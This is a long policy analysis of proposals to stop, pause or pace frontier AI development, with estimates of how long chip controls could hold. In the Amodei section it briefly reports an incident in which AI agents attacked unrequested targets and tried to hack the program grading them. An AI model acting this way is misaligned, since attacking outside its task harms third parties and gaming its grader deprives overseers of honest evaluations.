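American drug law includes both mild and intrusive controls. Astral Codex Ten compares chip rules with the controls on Xanax, an addictive anxiety medicine. Factories and pharmacies register, secure their premises and accept inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but hardly affects anyone else. The ban on cocaine, by contrast, led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. Xanax makers have a reason to comply that cocaine dealers lack, because they could lose a legal business. Chip-makers have much the same reason, but a researcher determined to publish a banned method might not.

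Habryka does not expect much stigma to develop around AI. He thinks that, by default, the lack of stigma will keep investment high and keep regulation from interfering with it. If governments did win broad support for something like the IAEA, he expects that strong stigma would already be a major reason investment was low. That stigma could also collapse at any point, and the world would then have less time than before because other sciences would have advanced in the meantime.

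How mild the controls can be depends partly on political success. Habryka is probably right that gentle enforcement would go a long way where most people already approve of the restriction, but a government can't expect it to work without that approval. A legislature might pass a research ban by a narrow majority after an accident, with many researchers opposed. The research would then be illegal but not stigmatized, and the government would have to enforce the ban more strictly or let it fail. The critics' prediction fits this unpopular ban much better than the popular one Habryka describes.

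A law might also create some of the disapproval it needs. Some supporters of a data-centre moratorium hope it would signal to researchers, universities and other governments that building AGI is wrong, making further bans easier to pass. This is possible, but Prohibition failed to turn enough Americans against drinking.

Scholl doubts that social pressure would be enough. Another participant had compared AGI to an engineered pandemic, which someone could probably already start from a garage, though hardly anyone would want to and nobody would help. Scholl replied that only an unusually deluded or evil person would want a pandemic, but very ordinary self-deception can convince someone that superintelligence is a grand thing to build. The other participant largely agreed, but thought explaining the risks and offering people better alternatives could change this.

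Stigma can also be intrusive. Some of its advocates expect people who regard AGI development as evil to monitor their friends, relatives and colleagues and report them to the authorities, as they would report human traffickers. They present this as an alternative to a government panopticon, but a researcher whose friends and colleagues inform on him has lost much of his privacy even without state surveillance. John Stuart Mill warned in *On Liberty* (1859) that social tyranny can be more formidable than many kinds of political oppression because it leaves fewer means of escape.

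### Carlsmith on political will

Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) examines the same obstacles at greater length. He too calls political will the first and most central bottleneck. He thinks sceptics judge what is possible too much by today's politics, even though AI may soon affect people's lives in ways that are hard to ignore. As a precedent for effort on the necessary scale, he cites the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars. Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI chips together, also depends on politics changing. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's own scenario has it outside the Overton window until 2028 or 2029.

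Carlsmith is less confident than Habryka about what would happen after governments agreed. He cites an estimate of algorithmic progress close to Scher and colleagues' factor of 3 a year. At that rate, a group with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped, and a group with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause, because researchers would have less compute for experiments, but AI systems that do research could speed it up again. He guesses that a large coalition could rely on compute limits for at least a few years, and perhaps a fair bit longer.

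He is also fairly optimistic about restricting algorithms within one country. Governments already outlaw some research on chemical and biological weapons, and he thinks serious enforcement generally deters people. But becoming highly confident that no secret project existed, even at home, would take a surveillance apparatus that he calls "extremely scary", and much scarier than anything compute limits require. How intrusive a research ban must be depends on how many hidden projects would be tolerable. Habryka's milder version could be enough if only large projects are dangerous, but Carlsmith's worry applies if one small project could cause a catastrophe.

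Carlsmith also argues that doubts about enforcement can prevent agreement, because people who foresee that a regime will fail are less likely to set it up. If states cannot verify each other's restrictions on algorithm research, each will expect the others to continue the research, which may make them less willing to limit chips as well. A legislator who votes against a research ban because nobody can enforce it creates a political obstacle for a technical reason. Habryka separates mild options from political consent, which is useful for comparing policies but leaves out how enforceability affects consent.

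The two also disagree about the length of a stop. Habryka wants decades to develop safer computers. Carlsmith thinks a stop that long would be hard to sustain, because political leaders change, many groups could develop AI unsafely, and research is difficult to monitor. He would use a shorter delay for safety research, much of it done by AI systems, and let developers proceed to the next stage once they met the required standards. He suspects that plans that give developers no way to proceed are less likely to be adopted, though he acknowledges that a complete shutdown is simpler and might appeal to more of the people calling for restraint.

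The harm from restraint that concerns him most is that it could concentrate power. Within a country, a regulator can approve AI systems without owning any, as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. There is no neutral body to do this between countries, so enforcement might fall to a single dominant state or to one joint project that also controlled the most advanced AI. Such a regime could give whoever ran it a dangerous amount of power even if it left every private computer alone.

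## The argument that rivalry and lost benefits rule out a stop

Some opponents of a stop would oppose it even if it didn't restrict anyone's liberty. They expect a rival country to keep developing AI, and they don't want to give up what AI could do for medicine and prosperity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes this view. But he also thinks the industry is moving too fast, and he wants Congress to slow it down.

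### Pacing instead of pausing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that two developments had changed his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

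He thinks a pause made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their safety was, in his view, like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two of safety research on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

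In a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Authoritarian states must not build AI first, he wrote, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Yet he also asked for laws that would bind every leading developer. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, a company would have to:

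1. assess the risks before it trains an advanced model or uses one internally;
2. submit its models to independent testing, with the government able to block unsafe ones;
3. give independent evaluators the access of an employee;
4. wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor;
5. meet safety thresholds before advancing its models further.

The wait is meant to slow a feedback loop. If each model speeds up work on the next, holding back the newest one gives people time to study it before it influences its successor. Research continues with older models in the meantime, so a 90-day wait should delay a company by less than 90 days. But the wait recurs with each such model, so a company that finished two a year would be unable to use its best model for this work for 120 to 180 days of that year. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's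 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, contrasts this with the much longer period Amodei wants in law. Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

Amodei expects companies to accept pacing because they can keep their commercial position and the United States can keep its lead. If every company waits, none falls behind the others, and customers still see rapid progress. Companies can also begin before Congress acts, with the evaluators confirming that each does what it promised. He relies partly on competition for staff. When recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, those companies become more interested in that practice.

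The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind gave early support to Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too. But a company can admit evaluators without slowing down, so this is weak evidence that it would accept a compulsory wait. National Review's Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for his proposals outside Anthropic. Some safety researchers think the wait is too short. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

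### The administration's case against mandatory rules

The Trump administration's argument starts from competition. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Chiang reproduces, calls unchallenged American leadership in technology "a national security imperative". In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, Trump attributes American leadership to the industry's talent and his government's refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He also acknowledges that advanced AI raises new security concerns.

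The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to test models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits what officials can do under that section but does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law. As a statement of policy, though, it conflicts directly with Amodei's second proposal, because letting the government block a model's release is a form of preclearance.

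On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Amodei, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general.) The text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, makes each company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. The signatories accept that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. The accord is voluntary for now, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or testing method.

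At the signing, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. If the first country to build very capable AI gains a lasting military advantage, even a few months in a licensing queue could be extremely damaging. A voluntary scheme can still warn officials about a dangerous model without that delay.

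The administration has not relied only on consent. In June it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "de facto licensing" that is voluntary in name only. On that reading, the administration objects to a standing legal requirement but will control particular models when it sees a threat. Developers may find this harder to plan for than a licence with published conditions.

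### Whether the American lead leaves room to slow

Rivalry with China is a powerful objection to a stop by the United States alone, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the US lead would last only about six months. Amodei proposes using some of the lead for safety and making it last longer with export controls. With fewer advanced chips, Chinese developers can't run as many experiments or train models as large, so the United States would lose less of its lead during a delay.

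The National reports that he asked Congress to pass the Match Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chips Security Act, which he said would strengthen controls on chips and the equipment that makes them. He would also stop China from using data centres remotely, protect models and research secrets from theft, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival's outputs. Such export controls already restrict compute. American politicians can support them more easily than a domestic cap because they target a foreign competitor, though American chip-makers lose sales.

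How long a delay the lead allows depends on its size. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plan, reports his estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A 90-day delay would use up half of a six-month lead or a quarter of a twelve-month one. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* puts the lead higher than Amodei does and agrees that it leaves room for reasonable precautions. This is a good reply to the claim that any legally required wait would lose the race, but a lead of months is too short for the decades of delay that Habryka wants.

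Export controls may also not preserve a lead. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* sets out the opposing view that overly strict controls encourage rivals to develop competing technology, which may end up better. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built advanced models despite the controls. The essay also warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, where most of the advanced chips are made. In that case, export controls would have gained time but increased the risk of war.

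An agreement that both countries could verify would change the argument, because neither would have to fear that the other was continuing in secret. Thezvi therefore asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included every relevant country. If he would not, his other two reasons have to justify the refusal without the argument about China. For verification to work, inspectors would need to discover a violation before the cheater gained a decisive advantage. Verification also removes only the fear of losing, so a government that wanted to win for its own sake would need to expect some penalty for cheating.

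People who favour an agreement disagree about whether export controls help to reach one. In a set of scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it has defended its advantage in compute. The Cairo Review essay argues that the controls block an international safety regime. Either could be right. A country that is behind might accept limits to stop the leader from getting further ahead, or reject them because they would keep it behind permanently. The state-run Global Times took the second view of Amodei's plan. Alberto quotes it as calling the plan an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

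The Toda Peace Institute says that if the risks are as large as Amodei describes, governance must extend beyond a coalition of democracies. It recommends drawing on arms-control experience to design verification that works between rivals who do not trust each other.

### What the US-China dialogue shows

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in late September 2026. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. At the White House, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. He also described the countries' economic competition as a race in which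 each tries to catch up, without winners and losers.

The Chinese government is evidently willing to treat AI accidents as a shared problem and to discuss them at the highest level, but the announced terms do not commit it to limiting the size of training runs, admitting inspectors or reporting how many chips it has. Rivals can use an incident channel while building as fast as they can. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in 1963 but did not agree to limit long-range missiles until 1972.

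The dialogue doesn't show that China would refuse a stop, either. Trump has rejected even a slowdown, so China has not had to respond to an American offer of mutual restraint. If the US offered to relax some export controls in return for inspections of Chinese data centres, China's response would reveal more about its willingness to accept a stop than further statements about human control would.

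### Benefits, delay and speculative danger

Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The usual reply is that a delay only postpones such cures. This is true for future patients, but people who die in the meantime would never receive them.

The strength of the lost-benefits argument depends on how long the delay lasts, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay would lose 30 million lives. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. A fifty-year stop would lose 1.5 billion lives at the same rate, and would have to reduce the chance of extinction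 by more than about 18 points to save more than it lost. People who consider extinction a serious possibility will find the benefits argument weak against a delay of a year or two, but much harder to dismiss against a stop that lasts for generations. The calculation overstates the loss if existing models keep running and researchers can use them to find some of the cures, as Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow.

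Sceptics object that nobody can measure these probabilities. A stop would certainly cost money and might lead to deaths, whereas the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent may never happen. Even Amodei considers much of the alarm of 2023 and 2024 exaggerated, with language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). But he also wrote in January 2026 that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. In the Hugging Face attack later that year, many agents pursued a harmful aim together without instructions to do so. The attack did not show that agents could cause a catastrophe, and Amodei's forecast that they soon might is a personal judgement.

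The objection that AI's dangers are speculative also weakens the argument from rivalry with China. The Cairo Review essay criticizes American policy for focusing on a decisive Chinese advantage whose timing and implications are speculative while ignoring concrete benefits. Anyone who thinks very powerful AI is too remote to be dangerous should also doubt that it will soon give one country a permanent lead. They can still oppose a stop because it would sacrifice ordinary medical and economic progress, but they have little reason to fear losing a few months to China.

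### Whether the rules would protect the companies that ask for them

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but calls his September plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai likewise found that the proposals in an earlier policy essay by Amodei overlapped closely with Anthropic's commercial interests. Rules can protect a large company because much of the cost of complying is fixed. If audits and legal work cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a new competitor might have to spend everything it had raised.

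Karpf also doubts that evaluators inside the companies would stay independent. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work inside banks because the government requires it. Karpf argues that evaluators paid a fraction of what the staff around them earn would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and that if the company's funders paid them well, they would depend on those funders. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts. Amodei's November essay answers part of this objection by asking for a legal duty, but Congress would still have to decide who chooses and pays the evaluators.

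Anthropic's conduct is better evidence than its interests. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with much of the November essay, but says the company had supported only one federal bill, which contained none of the essay's sensible proposals. Common Dreams describes that bill as an industry draft that would have overridden some state AI laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says that states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal law, and that obeying the federal law should not shield companies from lawsuits, neither of which obviously helps an established company.

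A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and a rule that covers only the most advanced models need not burden small competitors. The suspicion also applies much less to a stop than to pacing. A licensed company can keep selling its models while licensing makes it harder for newcomers to compete, but a ban on building more advanced AI, such as the one proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would take away the product that Anthropic's investors are paying for. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project worry that pacing would therefore be too lenient. Since nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, they expect companies to "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". To test Anthropic's intentions, Bullock suggests that someone draft the strong federal bill that Amodei's essay describes and that the company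 say publicly whether it supports the bill.

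## How long chip controls could hold before ordinary computers suffice

Even if rival governments agreed to a stop, controls on AI chips would work only while a dangerous model takes far more computing power than ordinary computers can supply. The civil-liberties objection rests on the premise that this will change. To estimate roughly when, suppose a frontier training run takes *G* times as many operations as an ordinary machine can do in a year, and the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of *g* each year. After ln(*G*) / ln(*g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm, the machine could train a model with that capability in a year.

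### A frontier model on one graphics card

A reasonable figure for the frontier run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much compute as runs that took between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's records is Grok-3, from February 2025. Newer models have probably used more than Grok 4, since the compute used in frontier runs has been growing about fivefold a year, but a frontier run five times larger would add only a year and a half to the answer at *g* = 3.

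The ordinary machine is a gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 5090, one of the best consumer graphics cards. The card can do about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at peak in a number format commonly used for training. At 40 per cent of that speed, it would do about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations in a year. *G* is therefore about 200,000, and its natural logarithm is 12.2. If *g* is 3, whose natural logarithm is 1.1, the card catches up in 11 years.

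| Yearly fall in compute needed (*g*) | Years until one card suffices | One card, if cards also improve | Sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 46.5 | 19.7 | 29.0 |
| 3× | 11.1 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| 6× | 6.8 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 10× | 5.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 16× | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 60× | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

The third column assumes that the same money buys a card 1.43 times as fast each year. This matches the 30 per cent yearly fall in the price of chip performance that Astral Codex Ten cites, though gaming cards may improve more slowly. The last column is for sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored. Such a cluster does about 2.5 × 10²³ operations in a year, so *G* is only 2,000.

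An error in the size of the gap changes the estimate much less than an error in the rate of algorithmic progress. If the true gap were ten times larger, the card would need two more years at 3× a year and less than one more at 16×. Hardware improvements shorten the wait most when algorithmic progress is slow. If a government held algorithmic progress to 1.3× a year but let manufacturers keep improving gaming cards, the 46 years would shrink by more than half.

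The formula counts operations but not memory. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, while a model with hundreds of billions of parameters takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The dates for one card are therefore probably too early, unless researchers also learn to fit the same ability into much smaller models. They have had some success. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat the company's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, released seven and a half months earlier, despite having less than half the parameters and using about a tenth of the training compute.

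### Where the yearly rates come from

The familiar 3× figure comes from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, not later stages such as teaching a model to reason step by step. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates, a guess of about 4× by Amodei and a figure of about 3× from Gundlach and colleagues. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Gundlach's team started from the price of running models, which can fall at a different rate from the compute needed to train them.

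The 6× figure is from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) on a single scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. They then described each model's capability *C* as

*C* = *k* ln(*F*) + *b*

where *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the training recipe. To find *k*, they used three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share a recipe but differ in compute, so the differences in their capability show what compute contributes. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

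That estimate depends heavily on twelve Llama models. It is 4× with *k* from the Llama 2 family alone and 20× with *k* from Llama 3.1. The estimate rises when extra compute seems to help less, because Ho and colleagues must then attribute more of the observed progress to better recipes. They report a full range of 1× to 50× and do not know why the Llama 3.1 models behave so differently.

The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that advocates an international halt to superintelligence. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is by Aaron Scher, also the first author of the draft treaty. He used a simpler method. For each of twelve score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, he fitted a line through the models that had successively set a record for reaching that level with the least training compute.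 The median of the twelve lines is a 16-fold fall in required training compute each year. An average using weights he chose himself is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

The twelve lines range from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The steepest begins with Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. The gap reflects xAI's inefficient recipe rather than a week of progress. After a critic raised such cases in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama model. The weighted average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, so the median is the more trustworthy of his two results.

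Scher previously believed the rate was 3×, as his treaty assumes. He now expects about 20× for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2× and 200×. His critic, asked for a forecast at one score level, predicted a fall of about 13× in a year but warned that this kind of measure overstates real progress. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Newer models also reason at length before they answer, so they need more compute each time someone uses them, which offsets some of the saving in training.

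Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by a researcher who worked on several of these estimates, gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2× to 50×. The author admits that the guess might change from day to day. Still, 3× a year now looks low as an estimate of how quickly copying an existing model gets easier, because it leaves out most of what developers have done since 2023.

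### Copying an old capability and reaching a new one

Scher's rates describe developers catching up to a strong model that already exists. These developers know that its capability is achievable, and they may learn how its makers did it. They can also train a smaller model on its outputs (distillation) or have it write training data. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities and took about 3 per cent as much compute to train. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, but Scher kept them, reasoning that people who are catching up will use whatever models they can get.

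Distillation, however, requires a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI points out that distillation makes an existing capability cheaper but does not let a developer go beyond the best existing model on the same budget. If governments capped training runs, the strongest models available to distill from would improve more slowly. Hobbyists might approach the level of the last uncapped models at Scher's rates and then slow down.

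The relevant rate therefore depends on whether the dangerous model already exists. The table shows when one card could reproduce something like Grok 4, which people have used since 2025 without a catastrophe. If a dangerous system would take 1,000 times as much compute with 2025 methods, *G* rises to 200 million. One card would then be enough after 17 years at 3× instead of 11, or after about 7 at 16× instead of 4.4. Those figures are probably still too short, because for much of that time there would be no stronger model to copy.

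AI capabilities would still improve under a cap on training compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that better training methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed fixed, compared with recent frontier progress of 0.55 units a year. The step from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was 0.56 units, so developers under a cap could still make a step of that size about every two years if research continued at its recent pace.

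### Whether research needs the chips too

Algorithms might not keep improving at that pace, because researchers use chips to find better ones. Habryka guessed that a hardware freeze would remove half of algorithmic progress. If so, and if progress is measured on the formula's logarithmic scale, a rate of 3× a year would fall to about 1.7×, and 16× would fall to 4×. One card would then need 22 years instead of 11 at the lower rate, or about 9 instead of 4.4 at the higher rate. Such a slowdown could extend the life of chip controls more than any plausible correction to the size of today's gap.

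The best evidence for it concerns methods that work better at larger scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with the LSTM, an older design for handling text, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch AI reviews. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. When they extrapolated the trend to 10²³ FLOP, the combined efficiency gain from all the improvements they studied was more than 20,000-fold. Nearly all of it came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

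On this account, much of the progress that analysts attribute to a stream of new ideas comes from a few old ones that help more as companies build bigger clusters. If companies could not build bigger clusters, that part of the progress would stop. A hobbyist with one card would also gain less from the same ideas than a company does. Gundlach's team estimates progress at 2.23× a year for runs of around 10²³ FLOP, and at that rate it would take about 15 years for one card to suffice. But they ran no experiment larger than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of 100,000.

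Researchers also need compute to find out which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Training GPT-2, OpenAI's small 2019 model, to reason would probably have been a waste of time even if someone had thought of it. In the discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one commenter argued that most of the ideas credited with saving compute would never have appeared without cheaper compute, because people found them by trial and error.

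Better data is a problem for this argument. Epoch AI thinks data accounts for much of the measured progress, and notes that capabilities recently improved during a year when training compute grew little. Developers can filter text or write practice problems without a larger cluster, though they still need some chips to test the results.

How much research would slow also depends on what the law restricts. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, dedicated AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic used only a small fraction of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. If governments banned new chips but left the old ones in use, these companies could keep expanding their experiments for some time by renting a larger share. A cap on the size of each run would still allow any number of small experiments. Limiting the total compute for AI research would slow research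 much more, but inspectors would then have to know what people were using their chips for.

In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one participant estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but did not show how they reached that figure. Removing that share would reduce a rate of 16× to 1.3×, the first row of the table. Another participant expected heavy limits on the supply of compute to gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, even if algorithm research stayed legal. A third thought researchers would probably discover a far more efficient learning method that ran on modest hardware. Past progress is weak evidence about that last possibility, because nearly all of it happened while researchers had more chips every year.

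### Training on many small machines

People who cannot buy a large cluster might link many small computers instead. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from a large cloud company spreading one training run over several of its own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that splitting a run across data centres is practical, with each site drawing perhaps a few hundred megawatts. Inspectors could still find buildings of that size, but volunteers pooling computers over the internet would be much harder to monitor.

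Astral Codex Ten defends Plan A partly by arguing that the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. This figure matches Epoch AI's comparison with Grok 4. The runs behind it include INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Astral Codex Ten notes that even the largest such run used AI chips at different sites, so it is not evidence that laptops could do the same.

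The main technical problem is communication, because computers that train one model together must keep exchanging corrections to its parameters. Over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, the simplest method would take about 5,000 years to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. Engineers have found ways to avoid much of this communication. In a method called DiLoCo, each machine works alone for up to 500 steps before it shares its results, which can cut the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Other methods compress the corrections, or split the model so that no machine has to hold all of it.

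These methods waste some compute. Splitting a run across eight groups of machines instead of one has the same effect as losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI calculates that a run split across 10,000 groups would need about six times as many operations. Epoch still expects much larger runs over the internet to be technically feasible, but it doubts that anyone will assemble enough machines. The largest active network it found is about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre.

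The compute used in decentralised training runs has been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI thinks growth will probably run out before then. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, was the largest of its kind. At its peak speed, it could have done a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the scale of GPT-4, in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin pays the people who take part, and neither network has had to operate in secret while governments tried to shut it down everywhere.

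Plan A also estimates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. A rough check suggests that this is plausible. Finishing 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 6 million laptops, each performing 10¹³ operations a second with no losses. If waste kept growing with the number of machines as it does in small tests, it would take about 250 million laptops, too many for anyone to recruit in secret.

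This reassurance weakens every year that algorithms improve. Astral Codex Ten estimates that making more consumer hardware would only double the total by the mid-2030s. Better algorithms could matter far more. If they improved 3× a year, the share of today's devices needed would fall from 5–10 per cent to 0.02–0.04 per cent in five years. At 16× a year, the same fall would take only two years. With several billion devices in use, 0.02–0.04 per cent is one or two million machines, and criminals have hijacked that many before without the owners noticing. Plan A therefore also aims to slow algorithmic research, and its estimate about phones is a poor argument for controlling chips alone.

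### Which assumptions give decades

Mild controls would last only a few years if the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by 16× or more a year and models like those of 2025 are already dangerous enough to worry about. Small clusters would become a problem before gaming computers did. At 16× a year, the treaty's allowance of sixteen unmonitored chips would have to shrink to one within a year to keep the same capability out of reach. At 3× a year, legislators would have about two and a half years to make the same reduction.

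Under less extreme assumptions, the controls last between one and two decades. If the current rate is 10×, as Epoch AI's reviewer guesses, and chip controls remove half of it, it would be almost 11 years before one card could reproduce Grok 4 and about 17 before it could train something 1,000 times as demanding. That is long enough for a temporary restriction to be useful, but no one could promise that the question of restricting household computers will never come up.

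Habryka's hope of more than a century would require much slower progress. For 100 years to pass before one card could match Grok 4, better algorithms and better cards together could speed up training by no more than about 13 per cent a year on average. If the dangerous system took 1,000 times as much computing to train, the limit would be about 21 per cent a year. Chip controls that merely slowed research would be unlikely to keep progress within either limit. Governments would have to stop nearly all research that makes training more efficient, and stop manufacturers from improving consumer chips.

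Progress might also reach a natural limit. The formula assumes the yearly saving will continue until a frontier model takes only 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Matthew Barnett's brain-based estimate for training human-level AI was about 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take one of today's cards 400 years. If training can't take much less compute than that, a single gaming computer may never be enough without better hardware, though sixteen H100s could finish in about four years. But the brain shows only that such efficiency is possible, and nobody has shown that engineers can't do better.

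## What controls on chips and data centres would intrude on

For as long as chip controls work, they place duties on whoever makes, buys or houses the chips. Two published designs describe those duties in detail. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, is a scenario in which joint American and Chinese rules on chips delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The other is the treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted in November 2025. (The treaty would also restrict research, which affects different people in different ways.)

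### Two designs, rule by rule

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, wrote some of Plan A's text. He lists the plan's chip rules in his defence of it and explains its aims in *Introducing Plan A*. The table compares the plan's chip rules with the treaty's.

| Rule | Design | Who is watched | What officials learn | What becomes illegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Both | Factories that make AI chips | How many they make and where the chips go | Supplying unapproved buyers |
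| Chip purchases | Plan A | Buyers of AI chips | Who they are and what they own | Reselling chips without permission |
| Chip register | Treaty | Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network links | Keeping such a cluster outside a declared site |
| Data centres | Both | Operators | How secure the site is and what its chips are doing | Running an uninspected site |
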